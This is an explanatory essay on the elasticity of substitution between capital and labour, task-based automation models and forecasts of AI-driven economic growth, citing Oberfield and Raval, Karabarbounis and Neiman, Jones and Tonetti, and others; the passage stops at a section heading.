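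Plants in areas with higher wages spend more on labour relative to capital. Where wages are 10 percent higher, plants use only about 3 to 5 percent more capital per worker, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is between 0.3 and 0.5 within plants. If σ were 1, they would use 10 percent more capital per worker, and the split of spending between labour and capital would be the same everywhere.

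High wages could result from unusual local technology, which would distort the comparison. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeat it using only the part of the wage differences they can trace to climate or to the growth of other local industries. For example, people accept lower pay to live in a pleasant climate, and climate has no obvious effect on how a factory uses machines. The estimates stay between about 0.3 and 0.6.

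A whole sector can substitute more easily than any of its plants. When wages rise, plants that use many machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from plants that use many workers. Capital per worker then rises across the sector even if no plant has changed its methods. In the simplest version of the model:

σ of the sector = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × ε

The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change. The index χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if each uses only machines or only workers. Within US industries, χ averages about 0.1. With a σ of 0.4 inside plants and an ε of 2.9, which allows for spending on materials, the formula gives 0.65. The full calculation, which also covers shifts between industries, puts σ for US manufacturing between 0.5 and 0.7.

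At such values, faster accumulation of machines would have raised labour's share of manufacturing income, but the share fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. Oberfield and Raval conclude that it fell because firms' demand shifted away from labour at given prices, which could reflect automation or offshoring. However, manufacturing is a small part of a modern economy, and σ may differ in offices or hospitals.

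### Falling equipment prices across countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) give the best-known estimate of σ above 1 in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. They attribute the fall in labour's share to cheaper investment goods, using data from 59 countries with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. Over that period, the price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by about 25 percent worldwide, but more in some countries than in others. If σ is above 1, labour's share should have fallen most in the countries where this relative price fell fastest.

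Karabarbounis and Neiman find this pattern, and their preferred estimate of σ is 1.25. At that value, cheaper investment goods explain about half of the five-point fall in labour's share of corporate income worldwide. Because the method uses only differences between countries, the worldwide fall cannot by itself produce a high estimate. Allowing for rising markups hardly changes the result. But when they use labour's share of income in the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, they can no longer rule out a σ of 1.

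A machine's purchase price is also only part of the cost of using it, because the owner bears interest and depreciation too. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, argue that using the purchase price alone biased earlier cross-country estimates of σ upwards. With a fuller measure of the cost of capital, they find only a weak link between that cost and labour's share. In most of their samples, labour's share rose where capital became cheaper, which implies a σ near or below 1. A further difficulty, raised in *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, is that the price of capital as a whole has changed little relative to output despite better technology.

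### What the wider literature finds

Young's own estimate of σ, based on 61 US industries from 1987 to 2021, is around one half. Young assumes that random changes in the productivity of labour, capital and intermediate inputs are unrelated to one another, and chooses the σ that best reproduces how the industries' inputs and productivity moved together. Young calls the assumption "heroic" but points out that every estimate from such data needs a strong one.

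A survey of many studies depends less on any one study's assumptions. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke collected 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 77 studies of the United States. According to Young, their mean for the whole economy is 0.54, and they consider values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible after correcting for known faults in some methods.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they attribute much of it to publication bias. Without such bias, imprecise estimates would be too low as often as too high, but in this literature they tend to be high. A likely reason is that σ cannot be negative, so researchers who get a very low estimate suspect a mistake and leave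 it out. Correcting for this bias alone lowers the average to about 0.5.

The average drops to 0.3 when Gechert and colleagues also adjust for whether a study uses differences between countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman do, and whether it leaves out the equation that links a firm's use of capital to the price of capital. The 0.3 figure therefore depends on a judgement about which methods are best, unlike the finding that σ is below 1.

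| Study | Evidence | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing plants, 1972–2007 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Investment prices in up to 59 countries, 1975–2012 | about 1.25 |
| Glover and Short | Cost of capital across countries | near or below 1 |
| Young | 61 US industries, 1987–2021 | about 0.5 |
| Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke | 2,419 published estimates for the US | 0.45 to 0.87 |
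| Gechert and colleagues | 3,186 published estimates | 0.3 after all corrections |

### How shares stay constant when σ is below 1

If σ is about 0.5, the growth of capital per worker since the nineteenth century should have reduced capital's share of income to almost nothing. That did not happen, so something must have multiplied labour as well. Economists call technology labour-augmenting if it has the same effect as adding workers, and capital-augmenting if it has the same effect as adding machines. With both kinds, the CES function gives:

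capital share / labour share = a/(1 − a) × (A_K K / A_L L)^ρ

The income shares of labour and capital stay constant if effective capital, A_K K, grows at the same rate as effective labour, A_L L. When progress is purely labour-augmenting, saving brings the two growth rates together. For example, if people save a fixed fraction of output and capital grows faster than effective labour, output grows more slowly than capital. Savings then add a smaller percentage to the capital stock each year, so its growth slows. If capital grows more slowly than effective labour, its growth speeds up.

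Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, credit Hirofumi Uzawa with proving in 1961 that steady growth requires technology to be labour-augmenting. The exception is when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is exactly 1, because labour-augmenting and capital-augmenting progress then have the same effect. The theorem is a problem for economists who believe that σ is below 1, because cheaper computers look like capital-augmenting progress. Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, show that with three or more factors of production, steady growth can include capital-augmenting progress if capital has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with at least one other factor, which need not be labour.

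The US record fits labour-augmenting progress. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the productivity of labour in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, while the productivity of capital fell by 1 percent a year.

Daron Acemoglu has argued that inventors have a reason to favour raising labour's productivity. Making an input 1 percent more productive raises output by 1 percent of that input's share of income. If labour earns 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in labour's productivity adds 0.6 percent to output, and the same improvement to capital adds 0.4 percent. If capital then accumulates until labour, now relatively scarce, earns 80 percent, the gains become 0.8 and 0.2 percent, so inventors concentrate on labour. Their inventions make effective labour less scarce, and labour's share falls back.

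This correction works only if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful, which directs invention towards capital and raises its share further.

### Indirect evidence

In their case against Piketty, Trammell and Patel also cite Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul, who found that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern. These countries have access to much the same technology at any one time, so comparing them partly separates the effect of accumulating capital from that of inventing new technology. But they also differ in their industries and institutions, which affect income shares.

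The labour-saving direction of invention supports the same conclusion if Acemoglu is right about inventors' incentives. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates for the two productivities would barely change with σ as long as income shares were stable, so they don't depend on assuming a particular value of σ. However, they largely reflect the fact that shares were stable while capital per worker grew, so they add little further evidence.

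Trammell and Patel also argue that growth would have accelerated if machines could produce without people. This argument is weaker against a σ only moderately above 1. Suppose that capital initially earns 40 percent of income and is worth three years of output, that people save a quarter of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With a σ of 1.5, output per unit of capital would fall towards 6 percent of its original level as capital accumulated. At that level, savings would replace only about a tenth of the capital that wore out.

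Capital alone could sustain growth only after machines had become more than nine times as productive, whereas a 50 percent improvement would be enough if people and machines were perfect substitutes. Centuries of steady growth are therefore strong evidence that machines could not replace people entirely, but weaker evidence against Piketty's proposed range of 1.3 to 1.6 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

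### From operated machines to AI

When a factory buys a faster press, someone still has to load it, repair it and decide what it should make. A low elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) in data on such factories shows how soon extra machines stop being useful to the staff who run them, but not what firms would do with machines that need no staff.

The estimates also describe responses to fairly small changes in prices. Oberfield and Raval define σ as the response to a small change in wages relative to the cost of capital, and they assume nothing about larger changes. Karabarbounis and Neiman study a fall in the price of investment goods of only 25 percent over more than three decades. If AI cut the cost of some kinds of work by 99 percent, firms would consider methods that nobody had reason to try before.

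A single σ for all capital may hide differences that matter for AI. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian studies a group of European countries and separates traditional capital from two other kinds: computing and communications equipment, and intellectual property, which includes software. He finds that these two kinds together are a gross substitute for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement. AI belongs mainly with computing equipment and intellectual property. Part of Jerbashian's result could come from the accounting rule that assigns all income from investment in software and research to capital.

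US data suggest that computing equipment is a gross complement to other inputs, meaning that its share of income falls as it becomes more abundant. Jones and Tonetti report that payments to the owners of computing equipment rose to about 4.3 percent of private business income around 2000 and have since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has multiplied enormously. This is the most relevant precedent for the compute that runs AI, although the computers of that period mostly needed people to direct them.

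Invention can also change σ, because σ describes the techniques that firms already know. Oberfield and Raval estimate σ by comparing plants in a single year, when all had access to much the same technology. They also model how inventors respond to a rise in wages. In that model, long-run σ lies between their original estimate and 1, so invention weakens the complementarity between capital and labour without reversing it. This result applies to inventions that make capital or labour more useful, but machines that take over tasks only people could do have a different effect.

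Jones and Tonetti's task model shows how that effect can raise measured substitution. They assume a σ of only 0.3 between tasks, but higher wages also make it profitable to automate more tasks. Suppose machines do half the tasks, people do the other half, and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, firms use about 3 percent more machines per worker, and an economist would measure a σ of 0.3. If the higher wage also leads firms to automate another 2 percent of all tasks, they use about 11.5 percent more machines per worker. The measured σ is then about 1.15, even though the σ between tasks is still 0.3.

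There is some evidence that the set of automated tasks has been changing. Young shows that if σ was 0.5, capital must have become less productive in the United States between 1987 and 2021, which is odd given how rapidly computers improved. Errors in measuring output would have to be implausibly large to explain this. Automation explains it better, because it spreads the same capital over more tasks and leaves less for each. At a σ of 0.5 between tasks, moving from 50 to 52 percent automation makes capital appear 7.5 percent less productive and labour 8.5 percent more productive, since people concentrate on fewer tasks. Some of the labour-augmenting progress that kept income shares stable may therefore have been automation.

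Estimates of how readily firms replace labour with capital depend on how many tasks machines can do at close to the cost of a worker. Few tasks were near that point in the periods the data cover. If AI brings many more tasks near it, firms could replace labour much more readily than these estimates imply, until they reach tasks that AI cannot do or can do only at a much higher cost than people.

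## When some tasks still need people

### Baumol's cost disease

In the mid-1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in the nineteenth century, while factories now make far more per hour of work. Orchestras and theatres still have to raise pay roughly in line with the rest of the economy, or their staff would leave. Their costs therefore rise relative to the price of factory goods. Gray (2018) defines this "cost disease" as the tendency of costs and prices to rise in sectors that cannot easily adopt new technology, relative to sectors that can.

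Baumol applied the idea to whole economies in his 1967 paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. The share of spending often falls in sectors where productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, and rises in sectors where it grows slowly. Economic growth slows as more of the economy consists of work whose productivity is hard to raise.

A hypothetical economy makes only cloth and concerts, and people want the two in equal amounts whatever they cost. At first a worker can produce one unit of either in a day, so half the workers weave and half perform. If weavers become ten times as productive, one worker in eleven can make all the cloth, and the other ten give concerts. Concerts now account for 91 percent of spending, and output of both goods has risen by 82 percent. A second tenfold improvement in weaving adds only 9 percent because nearly everyone is already performing,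 and no further improvement in weaving can raise output above twice its original level.

The example assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero between the two goods, but spending shifts towards concerts at any σ below 1. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in US data that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

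### From Zeira's model to a stable capital share

In the cloth example, machines never learn to play the violin. The task model covers the case in which they gradually take over work that people used to do. In its simplest form, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, output is a product of tasks:

Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

Each X is the amount done of one task, A is the general level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. A unit of labour does one unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task's share of spending is constant. If the exponents of the automated tasks add up to a, the whole economy has the Cobb–Douglas production function Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a), and capital earns a share a of income.

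Automation in this model raises both the capital share and the growth rate. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so if A grows at rate g, growth in output per worker equals g plus a times itself, which works out to g/(1 − a). If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work (weighted by spending), by 2 percent when they do half, and by 5 percent when they do four fifths.

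Both predictions conflict with the record of the twentieth century, when machines took over a great deal of work but neither growth nor the capital share had much of a trend. Acemoglu and Restrepo reconcile the two by supposing that inventors create new tasks for people as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead keep a fixed set of tasks and set σ between them below 1, which brings in Baumol's effect. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each of the others gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Output is then

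Y = A × (β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative. As in the task model of the first section, capital's share rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when capital accumulates. Automated tasks then become so cheap that people spend less on them in total, even though they use more of them.

These two opposing effects can cancel. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital's share to labour's, which is spending on the automated tasks divided by spending on the rest, equals (β/(1 − β))² divided by K/L. Suppose machines take on 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. When few tasks remain, (β/(1 − β))² grows by about 2 percent a year. Workers also concentrate on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding 2 percent more workers each year, and saving makes capital grow at that rate too. Because (β/(1 − β))² and K/L then grow at the same rate, the shares stop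 changing.

The table tracks such an economy, assuming that a unit of capital or labour produces one unit of any task it can do and that capital stays worth three years of output. Output per worker is relative to that in an economy without machines.

| Tasks done by machines | Output per worker | Capital share | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 8% | 92% |
| 90% | 73 | 27% | 73% |
| 99% | 6,700 | 33% | 67% |
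| 99.9% | 667,000 | 33% | 67% |

Between the last two rows, the spread of automation multiplies the ratio of capital's share to labour's by 102, and the accumulation of capital divides it by 99, so the ratio barely changes. Workers still receive two thirds of a far larger income, although they do only a thousandth of the tasks. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues that starts with no automation, capital's share likewise rises slowly and levels off at around a third.

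This result shows that near-complete automation is compatible with a high labour share, but not that this outcome is likely. The outcome requires machines to take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that some always remain. At 1 percent a year, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated takes about 230 years. Faster automation would raise capital's share, and if automation stopped while machines kept improving, capital's share would fall towards zero. Aghion and colleagues concede that economists don't know enough about how automation happens to predict which effect will be larger.

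### What a free task is worth

Economists call tasks like these weak links, because each one can limit total output no matter how much of the others gets done. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Michael Kremer named a model of economic development after the O-rings. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) concludes that growth may depend less on how fast AI improves than on whatever else holds production back.

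Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula for the most that AI could add by perfecting some tasks and leaving the rest alone. In the CES function, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of income. If a task becomes free and unlimited, its term vanishes, because an infinitely large number raised to a negative power is zero. If the task earned a share s of income, Y^ρ shrinks to (1 − s) times what it was. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

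output after / output before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, whose share they put at half of labour income, or a third of output. The table shows both cases, plus one in which the free tasks account for half of output. The last column is explained below.

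| σ between tasks | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (a third) | Half of output | Half of output, with workers and machines moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% | 1,500% |

If σ were 1, making even one task free would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ is lower. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a historical reason. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist reports that, in the published version of the essay, replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at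 σ = 0.2.

These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. That assumption is reasonable for software, which employs few people, but much less so for half the economy, because the people who used to do the free tasks would look for other work. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would change from −σ/(1 − σ) to −1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, this raises the gain from 35 percent to 169 percent, as the last column of the table shows. The actual gain would probably be between the two, because an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* discusses an estimate that, at σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce multiplies output by between 1.5 and 3, depending on how much labour moves.

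The software calculation also leaves out what better software might do in the rest of the economy. If cheap code lets machines drive lorries or keep a company's books, it automates tasks that account for far more than 2 percent of output.

Weak links also affect individual jobs. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and Jones argues that automating even 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise pay, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. When AI can do every task in a job, as may happen to Uber drivers, pay falls.

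### How much past growth came from automation

The formula gives a one-off gain, but growth depends on how quickly machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti try to measure that speed for the United States, using data on all private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and on four other industries from 1987 to 2017.

In their model, σ between tasks is 0.3, and a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain, is therefore

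productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general progress that affects everything equally.

Neither term is directly observable, so Jones and Tonetti work backwards from labour's overall productivity, which grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, this concentration adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth rate of labour's productivity. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 percent, so concentration adds 2.4 percentage points. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for the baseline, which is the growth in people's productivity at individual tasks. Apart from the benefits of education, which the official data already exclude, people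 were hardly any better at individual tasks in 2023 than in 1950. For total factor productivity to have grown by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

This calculation assumes that the tasks being automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, are often easy for machines, while easy ones, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for them. Firms would then automate the work that takes people the most effort.

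Official statistics don't record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector, limited to tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about a decade, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent over the same period, so the two opposing effects in the task model nearly cancelled out.

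Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over tasks that people still did in 1950. Automated work would have become ever cheaper, and capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. Because machines would have been improving a shrinking part of the economy, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1987, retail, software and motor vehicles would have lost at least half of their later productivity growth, but computer manufacturing would have lost only a fifth.

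The 87 percent depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, σ and the automation rate. It drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If ChatGPT overstated it by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. An overstatement is conceivable, since their instructions warned ChatGPT not to overlook tasks that are now fully mechanised. In their January 2026 draft, they called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft, machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people, compared with 3 points in the March version, and automation accounted for essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a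 summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

The finding that automation had to spread for growth to continue is more reliable than any of these percentages, because it holds whenever σ is well below 1 and machines improve faster than people.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A constant fraction of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Weak links slow it down, because perfecting the tasks that machines already do adds less and less to output.

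In the first of two simulations of the model, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, so AI continues the historical pattern. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Historical pace | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
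| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |

At the historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the pace of the computer industry, growth accelerates so much that income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income in a real economy can't become infinite, so the model stops being usable at that point. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a newer run of the fast simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

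Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, and capital's share falls towards zero. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes and capital's share reaches 100 percent. In an intermediate case, some tasks always remain for people, but fewer each year, and capital's share stays a little above a third. At the historical pace of automation, the three cases look the same for about 75 years, so economists could learn little from growth and income shares over the next few decades about which one lies ahead.

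Whether growth explodes in the middle case depends on a quantity that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the loop reinforces itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

This is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, at the historical pace and about 2 at the computer industry's pace. An automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would bring the historical figure to 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are much less precise than that. But near the threshold, growth accelerates so slowly that the error would matter little this century.

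Some of the slow acceleration also comes from an assumption. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti have to include an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percent a year in the model, and they assume it gradually fades. Growth would therefore pick up a little even without the flywheel.

### The value of σ

A σ of 0.3 is low even compared with the studies in the previous section, many of which put σ between capital and labour at about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are an upper limit for σ between tasks, because the estimates also include the effect of automating more tasks when wages rise. They also cite the falling income share of computers as evidence for a low σ.

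The first argument is sound, but the result depends on which value below that limit is chosen. At σ = 0.5 and the historical pace, the formula gives Φ = 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if that pace never changed.

Barnett instead estimates the same parameter from the Covid pandemic, when many people suddenly did remotely what they had done in person. This gives some idea of how well remote work replaces in-person work, and Barnett derives a range from 0.5 to 10. At the upper end, a thousandfold increase in remote workers would multiply output by 300. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that a CES function fitted to past changes was never meant for shocks of that size. People presumably moved online what was easiest to move, such as meetings, and a thousand times as many remote workers would soon run out of such work. The objection also applies to Jones and Tonetti, who take σ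 from equally ordinary changes and then apply it to tasks done in infinite quantity.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. Many people work with AI on the same task. An electrician rewiring an old house will finish sooner if AI reads the plans and finds the faults, even though nobody has automated the job. If most of the remaining tasks are like this, people would get better at them much faster than the 0.5 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, and the weak links would hold back growth less. Jones and Tonetti could reply that reading plans and finding faults are separate tasks that AI has automated, and that the work needing an electrician's hands would still take as long as before.

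### The pace of automation

The two simulations use the same σ and differ only in how fast machines improve, so in the model, the pace of automation determines whether growth is 2.5 percent in 2075 or explodes before 2060.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of weak links but argues that σ stops mattering once none of those links is human labour, and expects that to happen soon. The blogger also thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems that carry over what they learn from one task to another replaced systems built for single tasks. In the blogger's view, the effects of that change are still too small to appear in the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

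Jones and Tonetti list some work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, including caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, arguing that software no longer holds robots back and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering problems and the cost of training.

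Bayesian Investor's main evidence is a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which shows a steady rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The graph mostly covers work done on computers, so it is better evidence about coding than about work in kindergartens. Bayesian Investor claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks, and cites two projects in which robots learned dexterous movements. Those projects are evidence of progress, but they don't show when robots will be able to do such work. Jones gives the less encouraging example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a famous race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

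ChatGPT's estimates give some support to each side. In private business, automation has slowed slightly since 2000, despite the spread of the internet. In software, where AI arrived first, it has sped up a good deal. If other industries now follow software, the historical average will be a poor guide. But software may be unusual because its product is text that a machine can test, in which case the average would still be useful.

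In the published essay, quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, Jones calls this perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects. Conversable Economist is more confident that the effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two". The historical simulation supports that view, but in the fast one growth passes 6 percent by 2030.

### Routes around a weak link

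In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential and each idea improves machines at all automatable tasks by the same percentage. Coey objects that companies would instead direct research at whatever limited their output. According to Acemoglu, the same incentive leads inventors to focus on raising labour's productivity.

But companies have had this incentive since the Industrial Revolution, so the historical pace of automation already includes their efforts to get round weak links. Directed research would change the forecast only if AI made it more effective at the hardest tasks. Coey thinks it might, because AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work and choose promising experiments. In the model, each new idea makes the next one harder to find, and a parameter, set at −2, controls how much harder. Changing it to −1 would raise Φ by half, to about 1.4 at the historical pace.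 Coey adds that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own improvement.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input that can do the same tasks as people. Owners could build as many as they liked, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. This changes little for tasks that AI can do, because the model's machines already fill that role. The addition matters if a single kind of digital worker can learn almost any task, since many weak links could disappear at about the same time, rather than gradually from the easiest to the hardest, as in the model. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them, and provides no alternative forecast.

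Firms can also stop doing a task. A bank that closes its branches no longer needs anyone to greet customers at the counter, even though it has not automated that task. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as replacing an ox and plough with a satellite-guided tractor, but someone or something must still till the soil. The more businesses can redesign products to avoid work that only people can do, the more σ between tasks exceeds what it appears to be when products stay the same.

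Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to remain after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be things like energy. Such limits could slow growth as much as a shortage of people would, but they would not support wages in the same way. The income from a scarce input goes to its suppliers, who in this case would be the owners of power plants.

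## When capital can do every task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes and capital's share of income reaches 100 percent if machines can eventually do every task. Trammell and Patel call this case full automation, meaning that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People may still work, and may even earn high wages, but production no longer depends on them. How fast the economy grows and whether capital takes nearly all the income then depend on how useful extra machines remain as their number rises.

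### Jevons's coal argument

Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, at a time when many people there hoped they would make it last longer. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* describes one of his examples, the blast furnace. If furnaces need less coal for each tonne of iron, iron becomes cheaper, and customers buy so much more that the industry burns more coal than before. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

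The paradox is about the quantity of coal burned, but it is closely linked to spending. Suppose fuel is the only cost of steam power and engines become twice as efficient, which halves the price of power. If factories then use three times as much power, they burn 50 percent more coal and spend 50 percent more on power. If they use only 1.5 times as much power, coal use and spending both fall by a quarter. Spending on an input rises when its use grows by a larger factor than its price falls. The input's share of income rises if spending on it grows faster than total income. For AI's share to keep rising, people would have to keep more than doubling their use of it each time its price halved, however much they already used.

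Jevons calculated that coal consumption had grown more than eightfold since the start of the nineteenth century, while the population had only doubled. Britain was also getting richer and building railways, so efficiency cannot account for all of that growth. Jevons conceded that nobody could keep doubling the length of the railways or the size of ships, but thought that new uses of coal were "of an unlimited character". Demand for any one use of AI, such as translation, will likewise level off eventually, so total demand can keep up with falling prices only if people keep finding new uses.

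Jevons also expected coal consumption to grow at a nearly constant rate until mining became too difficult. Keynes found the argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). A few decades of fast-growing demand are weak evidence that demand will never slow down.

### Capital that produces more capital

If production does not need labour, output is proportional to capital:

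Y = AK

Here A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ (delta) of the capital wears out each year, capital gains sAK and loses δK. Capital and output then both grow at the same rate:

growth = sA − δ

For example, if capital is worth three years of output, A is one third. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year for as long as those numbers hold, without more workers or better technology. This capital-driven growth cannot last in an economy that needs labour, because new machines eventually have too few people to run them.

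Better technology also raises the growth rate permanently in such an economy. In the example above, doubling A raises growth from 3.3 to 11.7 percent a year, because the better machines also build new machines faster. If inventors keep raising A, the growth rate keeps rising. Where labour is the bottleneck, an invention that doubles what each worker can do eventually doubles output, after which growth returns to its old rate.

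Trammell and Korinek give a rule for comparing the two cases, ignoring depreciation. Capital would allow output to grow at the rate sA if labour were not a constraint, and labour-augmenting technology would allow a different growth rate if capital were not a constraint. Output grows at the lower of these two rates when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, and at the higher rate when σ is above 1.

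Robin Hanson estimated how much automation could raise growth, using a model in which the cost of capital halves every two years, a cautious version of the historical trend in computing. In the model, output grows by 4.3 percent a year while robots are too expensive to use, and by 45 percent a year once they are cheaper than workers.

Trammell suspects that the continual arrival of new goods could slow the acceleration of growth, or even block it for a time. But he thinks this effect is unlikely to be permanent, and he knows of nobody else who has modelled it.

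### Why gross substitutes are not enough

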